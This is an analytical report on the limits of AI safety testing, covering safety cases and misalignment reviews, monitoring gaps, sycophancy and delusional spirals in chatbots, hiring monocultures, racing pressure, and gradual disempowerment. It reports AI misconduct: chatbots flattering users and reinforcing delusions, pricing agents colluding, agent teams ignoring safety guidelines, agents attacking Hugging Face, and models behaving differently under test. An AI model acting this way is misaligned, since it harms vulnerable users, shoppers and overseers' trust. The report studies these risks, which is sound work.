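Because no single test can establish that a model is safe, developers have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. A safety case divides the conclusion into smaller claims and gives the evidence for each, so readers can see which claims depend on tests and which depend on something else.

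In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models sabotaging something important was "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic was publishing a 186-page report on several kinds of risk and had raised its risk rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

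Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims in its argument about misalignment. These include that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. The report also claims that safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model did turn out to be misaligned, and that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.

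If a conclusion needs five independent claims to be true, and each is 90% likely, the conclusion is only 59% likely. Claims that back each other up make a conclusion more likely. For example, if there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous and an independent 10% chance that the safeguards fail, the chance of both is 1%. Anthropic's argument contains both kinds of claim, but the backup is weaker than it looks if one mistake could undermine both the test and the safeguard.

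In October, METR published an outside assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that METR's embedded team later had. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but it made no cuts, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

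METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

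This verdict is reassuring, but it rests on limited capability. To show that a model's capability is limited, evaluators must establish an upper bound, which is what tests are worst at. METR could not establish one for Mythos 5 in June through tests alone. It relied partly on earlier trends and some information from Anthropic, and judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That approach is sensible and probably the best available. But the argument from limited capability weakens with each new generation of models, so the case for safety will have to rest more on safeguards and alignment training.

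A safety case also depends on the accuracy of its facts. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, the automated filters that detect dangerous requests, and retroactively worsened the company's assessment of one category of chemical and biological risk. Anyone who had relied on the classifiers in the meantime would have followed a well-reasoned argument to the wrong conclusion. The safety case format does make such a mistake easier to trace, because readers can see which claims depended on the classifiers.

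### Margins, better elicitation and gradual release

Defenders of testing can fairly say that no industry proves its products safe. If none of the 3,000 patients in a drug trial has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be one in 1,000, by the same 3/*n* rule. Regulators approve the drug if its benefits justify the risk, then monitor it for side effects. The comparison supports testing as one part of a system, but AI differs from drugs in two ways. Some users deliberately search for ways to make a model fail, and a model may behave differently because it is being tested.

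A safety margin leaves room for later enhancements and for some of what testers miss. Barnett and Thiergart recommend setting limits much more cautiously than would be necessary if tests were reliable, and halting development when a model crosses one until somebody makes a better case for its safety. But a margin doesn't help with dangers that nobody is measuring, and even a generous one can be too small. If a model became dangerous when it could exploit half of the buffer overflows, a warning line at 10% would look very cautious, since it is five times lower. GPT-4 Turbo would have passed with its first score of 5%, and better agent software would then have taken it past the danger level.

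Stronger elicitation reduces the need for a margin. Outside testers could get the same access as the developer's staff, including versions without safety training, permission to fine-tune and the best agent software. They could also allow more computation for each attempt, since UK AISI found that raising the limit changed how capable its agents appeared to be. To measure how well their methods work, they can deliberately hide an ability in a model and check whether another team finds it, which gives at least a rough value for *s*. These steps make a model's failure on a test more informative about known skills, but they can't show that the model lacks an ability no human has, and they don't account for enhancements invented after the test.

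Gradual release addresses rare failures and the difference between a test and real use, the two problems that laboratories handle worst. If a developer first offers a model to customers who use it 100,000 times a day, 30 days without a failure gives three million clean uses and an upper limit on the failure rate of one in a million. For a model with 100 million daily uses, that means at most about 100 failures a day, compared with the 30,000 allowed by ten thousand clean laboratory trials.

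This calculation depends on the developer noticing failures. If its monitoring catches only half of them, the limit doubles. Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed one case in four, even though break-ins are fairly conspicuous. The calculation also depends on the first customers resembling later ones, which is unlikely when a developer begins with vetted companies and later admits everyone, including criminals.

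Gradual release works best for failures that are small enough to learn from and easy to reverse. If a model sometimes deleted customers' files, a month of use by a few thousand customers would probably reveal the fault, and the developer could fix it before millions of people were exposed to it. But the first time a model helped someone create a pandemic virus could lead to disaster, so the developer would need strong safeguards before the first customer used it.

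## Harms to people that tests could measure but seldom do

Part of the sixth assumption behind relying on tests is that testers look for the dangers that matter. Government testers have mostly checked whether a model can help with weapons, is skilled at hacking or shows signs that it might escape control. But a chatbot can tell a patient to take the wrong dose, recruitment software can mark down applicants with foreign names, and a lonely person can come to depend on a program that flatters them. These harms usually come from a particular model or product, unlike those that arise only when many systems interact. Researchers can measure most of them, at least in part.

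| Harm | One way to measure it | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Give the model pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and compare its ratings | How employers use the ratings |
| Loss of privacy | Try to make the model repeat personal details from its training data | Secrets that users reveal in conversation |
| Dangerous advice | Ask doctors to grade its answers to patients' questions | Whether patients follow the advice |
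| Emotional dependence | Follow a group of users for several months | People who would never join a study |
| Environmental cost | Meter the electricity and water a data centre uses | Effects on the local grid and water supply |

### How the remit narrowed

In 2023, both the White House commitments and Biden's executive order touched on some of these harms. The UK government promised in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that AISI would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to a complete loss of control. The institute's founding document listed psychological impacts, privacy harms, manipulation and systemic discrimination among the things AISI would test for. AISI expected to do some of this after release, using incident reports and data on how people used the products. In February 2024 the institute's chair, Hogarth (2024), announced that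 Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would lead its work on effects on society.

The company frameworks of 2023 attached consequences only to catastrophic risks. A model could not cross any of their thresholds by discriminating against job applicants, however badly.

Britain then narrowed AISI's remit. In February 2025 the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* renamed the institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that its work "won't change", and Hogarth said that it had focused on security from the start. Both statements are hard to reconcile with the founding document. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who objected to the change.

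UK AISI still lists some social questions among its research areas, including how AI could influence people's views and reduce their autonomy, and how society can become more resilient as AI spreads. A study of emotional dependence could fit under the first, but a study of biased hiring probably could not.

The United States moved in the same direction. Trump's order of June 2026 set up classified tests for hacking ability alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a shift from AI safety under Biden's order to AI security. Brianna Rosen of IAPS, a policy research group, called the focus on hacking "understandable" but added a caveat about future models.

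### Why governments test for the worst dangers first

Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wanted AISI to concentrate on the most serious risks. He pointed to a clear rise over the previous 18 months in the AI abilities most relevant to national security. He added that his department was already dealing with bias through other work, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways to reduce discrimination.

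Expertise is also scarce. AISI had recruited only 23 technical researchers by February 2024. As the UK government argued when it founded the institute, only governments can run national security tests, because these require very sensitive knowledge. A university can compare a model's ratings of job applicants, but it can't check a model's advice on nerve agents against classified research. It makes sense for a small public institute that has to choose to do the work nobody else can.

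The argument from severity is strong too, since a pandemic could kill millions of people and nobody could undo it. But common harms can add up to a similar total. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 10 million people. That is an average of 1,000 deaths a year. If 500 million people use the same model and its medical advice kills one in a million of them each year, that is another 500 deaths. A rare catastrophe therefore doesn't automatically outweigh a small risk to a huge number of users, and testers would find the risk from medical advice much easier to measure.

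The claim that others are dealing with bias is the weakest of the three. Supporting new remedies for discrimination is useful, but it does not replace testing each new frontier model for bias, and Kyle's letter did not name anyone who would do that testing.

### Who reports on social harms

Developers and outside researchers are responsible for some of the other half. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), presented at ICML in 2026, examined what both groups publish on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Between July and October 2025, the researchers collected 186 reports that developers had issued with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders.

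Each report received a score from 0 to 3 on each subject: 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to make sense of the result. Developers' own evaluations averaged 0.77 and outsiders' averaged 2.64.

That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers found outside studies by searching for each subject, so those studies were included because they covered it, while developers' reports counted even when they didn't mention it. Still, 0.77 is low, less than the score for a vague mention.

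The trend over time is more revealing. This table gives developers' average scores for models released in the third quarter of each year.

| Quarter | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental cost | Privacy | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 Q3 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 2023 Q3 | 12 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 Q3 | 22 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
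| 2025 Q3 | 11 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0 |

Reporting on environmental impact almost disappeared, while reporting on bias fell sharply and then partly recovered. Small changes between quarters mean little, because each quarter covers few models and the mix of developers varies. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. Meta, for example, reported detailed bias tests for its early Llama models but mentioned bias testing only vaguely for its most recent release.

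The researchers interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models, and some were frank about the reasons. One said evaluations run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said bias was not a priority in the current political climate and was "something we downplay". Another said companies leave out environmental figures to avoid looking bad. Sensitive content got the most attention, apparently because companies worry that an offensive answer will damage their reputation.

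Outsiders can fill some of these gaps. Anyone who can use a model can test it for bias, and outside researchers often do this more thoroughly than the developer. But they can't measure what a data centre consumes or find out what a company pays its content moderators. One interviewee complained that some cloud companies won't even disclose a data centre's postcode, which makes it hard to assess the environmental effect of its electricity use. Only about 8% of developers' release reports covered labour conditions, and outsiders published almost nothing on the subject.

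The study measured what developers publish, so a company may have run good tests and kept the results private. It also didn't judge the quality of the published tests. It left out reports by AISI, METR and Apollo Research because they covered other subjects, such as biosecurity. The testing that governments rely on and testing for social harm have become almost separate fields.

### Three layers of evaluation

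None of the seven subjects in the study is emotional dependence, because Reuel and colleagues looked only at properties that a developer can assess without studying people. In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, proposed a broader scheme. The researchers, all from Google DeepMind, divided evaluation into three layers:

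1. **Capability.** Testers examine the AI system and its parts, for example by checking how often it makes false statements.
2. **Human interaction.** Researchers study people using the system, to see whether they believe the false statements and who is most easily misled.
3. **Systemic impact.** Researchers look at the wider effects on society, the economy or the environment, such as whether people lose trust in the news.

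Each layer adds context. A false statement may do little harm if the product labels it clearly, and a misleading product may do little harm where people can turn to good fact-checkers. Researchers can work on the three layers in any order or all at once.

Weidinger and colleagues collected the existing evaluations of social and ethical risks and found that most belonged to the first layer and that three-quarters tested only text. Testing had large gaps even for well-studied harms. They found 83 evaluations of how AI systems represent different groups of people, but many of the tests for discrimination covered only gender or skin colour, not age, religion, disability or social class.

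Developers have reason to prefer the first layer, capability testing, because they can rerun a test on every new version of a model and use the score to improve it. A study of users takes months and may be out of date when it ends, but some harms also take months to develop.

### A delusion that grows over weeks

In a hypothetical case, a man tells a chatbot that he may have discovered a new law of physics. At first the chatbot suggests that he check his work with an expert. He returns every evening for six weeks, and by the end it is telling him he is a genius the world isn't ready for. He has stopped sleeping and no longer talks to his family.

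A first-layer test might give the model one message from a deluded user and grade the reply. This chatbot would have passed such a test on the first evening. *AI Psychosis* (2026) warns that replies that seem harmless individually can reinforce a delusion as they accumulate, and that most chatbot safety research still tests single prompts.

The main cause appears to be sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. According to *Lost in Delusion* (2026), training on human ratings pushes models to favour agreeable answers over true ones. Developers can test for this, but they haven't always done so. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes the company's release of an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o in 2025. The company's pre-release tests "generally looked good", and the few users who tried the new version seemed to like it, though some expert testers thought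 its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while but had no test for it when deciding on a release.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards were less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that broke its own rules.

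*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real conversations of this kind. It used 589 extracts, mostly about 20 messages long, selected from the transcripts of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. Each model received an extract up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply, then did the same for the user's later messages. Another model judged the replies for 16 kinds of behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion, claiming to love the user or discouraging self-harm.

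| | Replies that promoted delusions | Replies that discouraged harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 86.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 63.2% |

GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced, did much better than the older models. But newer and larger models were not better in every respect, and every model showed some of the harmful behaviour. The small Qwen model seldom promoted delusions but almost never discouraged a user from violence or self-harm, so testing for only one of these behaviours would have been misleading.

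Adding 350 earlier messages from the same conversation raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. A developer that tests only short extracts will therefore tend to underestimate the danger.

The study's eighteen people can't represent everyone who uses a chatbot, and the judging model had agreed with human annotators only about 78% of the time. The users' messages were also fixed, so the test could not show what would have happened if a better reply in the first week had changed the user's mind.

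To learn that, researchers have to study people, which is the second layer. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that every participant had talked to a chatbot that professed love or close friendship, and that conversations containing such declarations were about twice as long. The declarations may have kept people talking, but a longer conversation also gives a chatbot more chances to make them. An experiment could separate the two explanations, but no ethics committee should let researchers expose vulnerable people to a chatbot expected to harm them.

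Companies can instead study the conversations that people are already having. Anthropic ran an automatic classifier over conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance and found sycophancy in 9% of them, according to a passage quoted by Willison. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Both subjects come up often in delusional conversations, so the overall rate understates the problem in the cases that matter most here.

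The third layer concerns the whole population. Suppose a chatbot seriously worsens the delusions of one user in 10,000. A trial with 1,000 people would have about a 90% chance of finding no cases, but if 100 million people used the chatbot, 10,000 of them would be harmed. Finding them would require both the company's chat logs and hospitals' patient records, and nobody holds both.

Measuring this harm has already helped to reduce it. *AI Psychosis* reports experiments in which scoring each new message for signs of delusion and giving the model the score slowed or reversed the drift towards delusional language. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes work with mental health experts to improve how ChatGPT responds to psychosis, self-harm and emotional reliance. But in 2026 OpenAI still called it "a difficult, long-term challenge" to recognise a risk that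 becomes clear only over time.

### Testing a model and testing a product

The man in the example was using a product, not a bare model, and the experts the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed in 2024 thought this distinction very important. The institute contrasted AI with paracetamol, which comes in millions of identical tablets with known uses. Two products built on one model can differ so much that a fault in one doesn't exist in the other. The institute also found that standard sets of test questions were "too static" to assess a conversation.

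*DelusionEval* contains some evidence that a chatbot product can behave worse than its underlying model. GPT-4o had written at least 64% of the chatbot replies in the original extracts. When Moore and colleagues ran GPT-4o on the same extracts outside ChatGPT, 50.3% of its replies promoted delusions, compared with 86.2% in the originals. Much of this drop was to be expected because they had picked out the worst conversations, but they also suspect that ChatGPT's instructions and its memory of earlier chats made its replies worse. OpenAI had found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

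A company that builds on somebody else's model might tell it to act as a devoted girlfriend who never wants the conversation to end. A test of the model would not reveal how dependent that company's customers become.

The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended tests designed for particular uses and for the regulators who oversee them. ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* gives the example of healthcare tests for healthcare regulators. The institute also wanted people affected by AI to help design the tests, which rarely happens. Someone who has recovered from a delusion may well spot a dangerous reply that an engineer would miss. Nobody could test every product this thoroughly, but regulators could start with those meant for patients and children.

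### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI in their own state courts, accusing it of breaking consumer protection laws. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or hurt others, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the states also accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to win users' trust and then abusing that trust by reinforcing users' delusions.

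The states also say that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. If that is true, the company's tests missed the harm and also gave customers a reason to be less careful.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. It said no system could be perfect, but it would keep adding safeguards with experts' help and wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual content. Fortune notes that all the incidents in the lawsuits may predate that version. The states doubt that the current version is any safer. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said in October that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

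These are allegations, and the courts will have to decide whether ChatGPT caused the injuries or whether some of the users would have come to harm anyway. Lawsuits are a slow way to learn about a product because they begin after people have been hurt, but they can force a company to hand over internal records. Here, those records could show whether OpenAI tested ChatGPT for these harms and what it did with the results.

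## Structural risks that no test of a single model reveals

The states suing OpenAI can blame one company and one product. Other harms come from the way many people, companies and AI systems affect one another. A regulator could miss these harms even after testing every model involved, because each model could seem normal on its own.

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) called for a structural perspective on such risks. They contrasted it with the usual focus on misuse, in which somebody uses AI unethically, and on accidents, in which a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, such as a criminal making a fake video or a car misreading the road. The harm would have been much less likely if that person or system had behaved differently. When a risk is structural, changing one participant's behaviour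 does little to reduce the danger. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the slide.

One example concerns nuclear weapons. A country might develop AI that is very good at finding another country's hidden missiles and submarines. Even if the AI works as designed and nobody misuses it, the other country could no longer count on being able to retaliate after an attack, so in a crisis it would have a reason to strike first. Testers could measure how accurately the AI finds submarines, but greater accuracy would increase the danger.

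### Ten employers and one applicant

Ten employers each use a model to screen job applications, and each model wrongly rejects one suitable applicant in ten. If the models make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject a given suitable applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten employers use the same model, it makes the same mistake each time, so the chance is one in ten.

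The table shows what happens when a million suitable people each apply to all ten employers.

| | Ten independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate that a tester would find | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong rejections in total | 1 million | 1 million |
| People whom all ten employers wrongly reject | Almost certainly none | 100,000 |

A tester who examined the models one at a time could not tell the two situations apart.

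An algorithmic monoculture arises when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models hiring by companies that choose between a shared algorithm and their own less accurate judgement. It shows that each company can have good reason to switch to the shared algorithm, even though the companies' hiring decisions become worse overall once they all switch.

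The best real-world evidence comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which examines records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by a company called pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model for each job used the results to decide whether to recommend them. Of the people who applied for ten jobs, the models rejected 4% for all ten. Ten independent decisions at the average rejection rate of 41.8% would reject only about one applicant in 6,000 every time, though this comparison is rough because rates varied between jobs. In an earlier experiment, other researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies and found that repeated rejections were about as common as independent decisions would produce.

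Bommasani and colleagues also had pymetrics run 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant passed at least 52. But to bring the risk of being rejected for every job below one in 1,000, people would have had to apply for 25 jobs like those they had chosen. If the models' decisions had been independent, ten applications would have been enough.

The study had no separate measure of how good the applicants were, so it can't show how many of these rejections were mistakes. Some people may have been unsuited to all ten jobs. The study also covers only one vendor with an unusual method, and its records end in 2022.

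*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) defends shared algorithms and points out that a single ensemble built from all the competing algorithms can do at least as well as the separate ones, and often better. If the ensemble in the example rejected an applicant only when at least six of the ten independent models would, it would wrongly reject about 147 of the million suitable people. All ten employers would turn those 147 away, but the total number of wrong rejections would fall from 1 million to about 1,470.

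This is a strong defence, but it depends on rival vendors pooling their models and on the models making different mistakes. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed that systems which share components, such as training data or an underlying foundation model, tend to fail the same people. Ten vendors that all built on one frontier model might therefore offer much less variety than ten vendors with independently built models.

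### Competitive pressure to cut safeguards

In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. The crash was partly a result of these incentives, though commentators first blamed the car's vision system.

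The same pressure can affect companies that would prefer to be careful. In this example, which uses invented profits, two developers with similar models are each deciding whether to spend another month on safeguards.

| | B waits | B launches now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | $100 million each | A gets $50 million, B gets $140 million |
| **A launches now** | A gets $140 million, B gets $50 million | $90 million each |

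Whatever B does, A earns more by launching now, and the same is true for B. So both launch, and both earn less and have weaker safeguards than if both had waited. A test might well reveal the weak safeguards, but replacing A's managers with more cautious people would mostly let B take the market.

Anthropic essentially cited competitive pressure in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause alone. That is good evidence that companies feel the pressure, although nobody has measured how much it reduces safety. Competition can also improve safety if customers can see which product is safer and will pay for it. Published test results could help customers see this, a benefit of testing that has little to do with stopping a release.

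### Interaction among many agents

Developers mostly test AI agents one at a time, but companies increasingly use them in groups, and agents from different companies interact in markets. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a group can fail. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude.

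To demonstrate a failure of coordination, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, following an Indian convention. Each model could have passed a test based on its own country's convention, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with two of 40 for models without this training.

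In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis and Leibo (2026) studied conflict over shared resources. They asked models to write strategies for three games in which each player gains by being selfish but everyone loses if all players are. The models then turned the strategies into code so that hundreds of agents could play. When agents copied whichever strategies scored highest, selfish strategies came to dominate the larger groups, and the groups as a whole did badly.

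Collusion has received the most study. In experiments by Fish and colleagues, summarised in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), pricing agents settled above the competitive price without being told to collude. They seemed to keep prices high partly to avoid starting a price war. When the researchers inserted a concern about price wars into an agent's reasoning and reran the experiment from that point, prices rose.

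*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) varied the number of agents, all of them "patient", meaning they gave weight to future profits.

| Agents in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 5 | 3% |

Pairing a language model with an older type of learning algorithm ended the collusion, because the older algorithm could not interpret the language model's signals. A variety of models therefore protects shoppers, as it does job applicants, but in the driving experiment it caused the ambulance to be blocked, so regulators can't assume that a more varied set of models is safer.

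Even a team of AI agents working for one owner may behave differently from its members working alone. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with safety guidelines. The teams got better business results but followed the guidelines less closely. According to *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), agents in teams tend to stay within their assigned tasks even when they see harm they would have acted to stop if working alone. People in groups similarly fail to act when each assumes that somebody else will help.

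Nearly all this evidence comes from simulations, and the results depend heavily on the number of agents and the wording of their instructions. The experiments show convincingly that a group can behave worse than tests of its members suggest, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens in real markets. At least one serious case has occurred outside a simulation, when agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, expecting the attack to help their group.

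### Concentration of power

A model's test score does not depend on its market share, but a mistake, a price rise or a political instruction from its owner matters far more when the model has 90% of the market than when it has 2%. Bommasani and colleagues note that by May 2023 more than 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, and eight of the ten largest federal agencies used the same hiring vendor, HireVue. A long failure at HireVue could have delayed hiring across thousands of employers.

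Economic power could become political power. A successful AI company can afford more computing power, which helps it build better models and win more customers. If those models replace many workers, income moves from wages to the owners of AI companies and data centres. Governments then collect more of their taxes from a few firms and less from the public, so they have less reason to keep the public satisfied.

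*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this to countries that live on oil revenue, where rulers depend less on their citizens' work. It proposes that governments tax AI use before they lose the incentive to do so. The comparison is helpful but inconclusive. Norway also earns a great deal from oil, yet it remains a democracy with generous public services, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil.

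This sequence can happen without anyone planning to seize power. The early steps are fairly easy to observe in market shares and tax receipts, but the political step is still mostly inferred from other industries and countries. Some evidence also points against a lasting monopoly in AI, since several companies sell models of similar strength and open-weight models follow within months.

### Gradual loss of human influence

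In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues described a more extreme possibility, which they called gradual disempowerment. People might permanently lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing it. The argument needs roughly five premises:

1. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at most work, including management, government and the making of culture.
2. Institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and voters.
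3. Competition pushes companies and states to replace people, even if many leaders would rather not.
4. Losses in one area weaken people's position in others. For example, people without economic power find it harder to influence politics.
5. Nobody reverses the process before people have lost the means to do so.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* first objects that even if nobody earns wages, people will still own companies, land and shares. AI can invest on their behalf, and governments can tax the proceeds. Humans would still hold the wealth, though it would be concentrated among very few of them.

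Defenders of the hypothesis reply that ownership depends on a state willing to enforce it. Someone who loses her savings today can still work, but someone who lives entirely on investments and loses them has nothing to bargain with. They add that formal power can become empty, since British officials still collect taxes in the king's name though he has almost no say in how the government spends them. Critics of this example answer that kings lost power through civil war, execution and revolution, so their decline hardly shows power slipping away unnoticed.

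Another objection is that if AI systems are aligned and truthful, they will warn presidents and chief executives that they are about to lose control, and a few dozen powerful people should be able to agree on a way to prevent it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* therefore treats everyone losing power as about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The number is a guess from an essay presented as rough notes.

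An AI system may faithfully serve an institution instead of any person in it. A ministry's AI might protect the ministry's budget and procedures whoever the minister is. Leaders may also understand the danger and still fail to agree on who should give up what, as countries often do over climate change.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes the fifth premise. He argues that such scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as strikes, protests, new political parties and refusal to use the technology. History gives little reason to expect a society to slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička doesn't find this fully reassuring, because the expectation of powerful AI could itself cause sudden upheaval, much as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank.

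A gradual process also gives people time to respond, and they could use AI to help. This is a good reason to think the danger less urgent than a sudden takeover, but a weaker reason to wait, because the process would make responses such as votes, strikes and consumer boycotts less effective.

It seems considerably more plausible that most people would lose influence while a small group keeps it than that everyone would lose it. The two outcomes would feel much the same to most people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also asks whether handing decisions to AI would be bad if the AI were wiser and better motivated than human leaders. That depends on whether people could still take the decisions back.

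### What the labour market shows so far

The evidence from 2026 bears mainly on the first premise. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June. They found no widespread job losses, but employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed work. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

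In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for the effect in a national survey and found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching for one didn't change that conclusion. Both studies could be right, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a different job and so not be counted as unemployed.

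The evidence from France is similarly mixed. In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in the occupations most exposed to AI. Total employment did not differ significantly between companies that used AI intensively and other companies.

This is reasonable evidence that hiring has changed, but much weaker evidence that AI caused the change. In the American payroll data, the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI. National surveys also show a smaller gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive indicators, not causal estimates. Even proof of an effect on jobs would be weak evidence that governments had become less responsive to citizens.

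Studies of how people use chatbots come a little closer to addressing structural risks. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations and explains how they might add up. If teams of people and AI produce work that reflects human values less well, but outcompete people working alone, more and more important work could drift away from those values. The study presents this connection as possible, and describes the gradual drift as more permanent and structural than anything in a single conversation.

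### Simulation, field studies and monitoring

A test of a single model examines an identifiable system, usually happens before the harm, and produces a result that somebody could act on. No method for studying structural risks has all three advantages.

| Method | When the results arrive | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Before release | Researchers can change one condition at a time | It may not resemble real life |
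| Field study | After people have used the systems | It records what happened to real people | Researchers need private data |
| Economic monitoring | Continuously | It can cover a whole country | It seldom identifies the cause |

Simulation comes closest to an ordinary test, and it is best suited to the dangers of interacting agents. Before launch, a developer could run its agent with copies of itself and with competitors' agents. It could not try every combination, since 20 agents can form 15,504 different groups of five, and changing any agent's instructions would add more cases. Hammond and colleagues therefore want researchers to check how well simulations match what happens after release. Without such checks, a simulation that shows no problems deserves little confidence.

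Field studies are more convincing but slow. Bommasani and colleagues published their study in 2026, but the applications it covers ended in December 2022. They also needed the vendor's cooperation, and they fear their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data. They suggest that legislators consider giving researchers a legal right of access, as the EU already does for the largest online platforms.

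Economic monitoring would be more useful if governments decided in advance what would make them act. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now publish AI economic indicators, but no minister has to do anything if the 19% gap becomes 30%. A legislature could require a public inquiry and extra money for training if the gap stayed above a chosen level for a year. That would let it help young people find work without first proving that AI was responsible. This would be harder to do for political influence, because there is no agreed measure of how much say citizens have.

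### Which laws should deal with these risks

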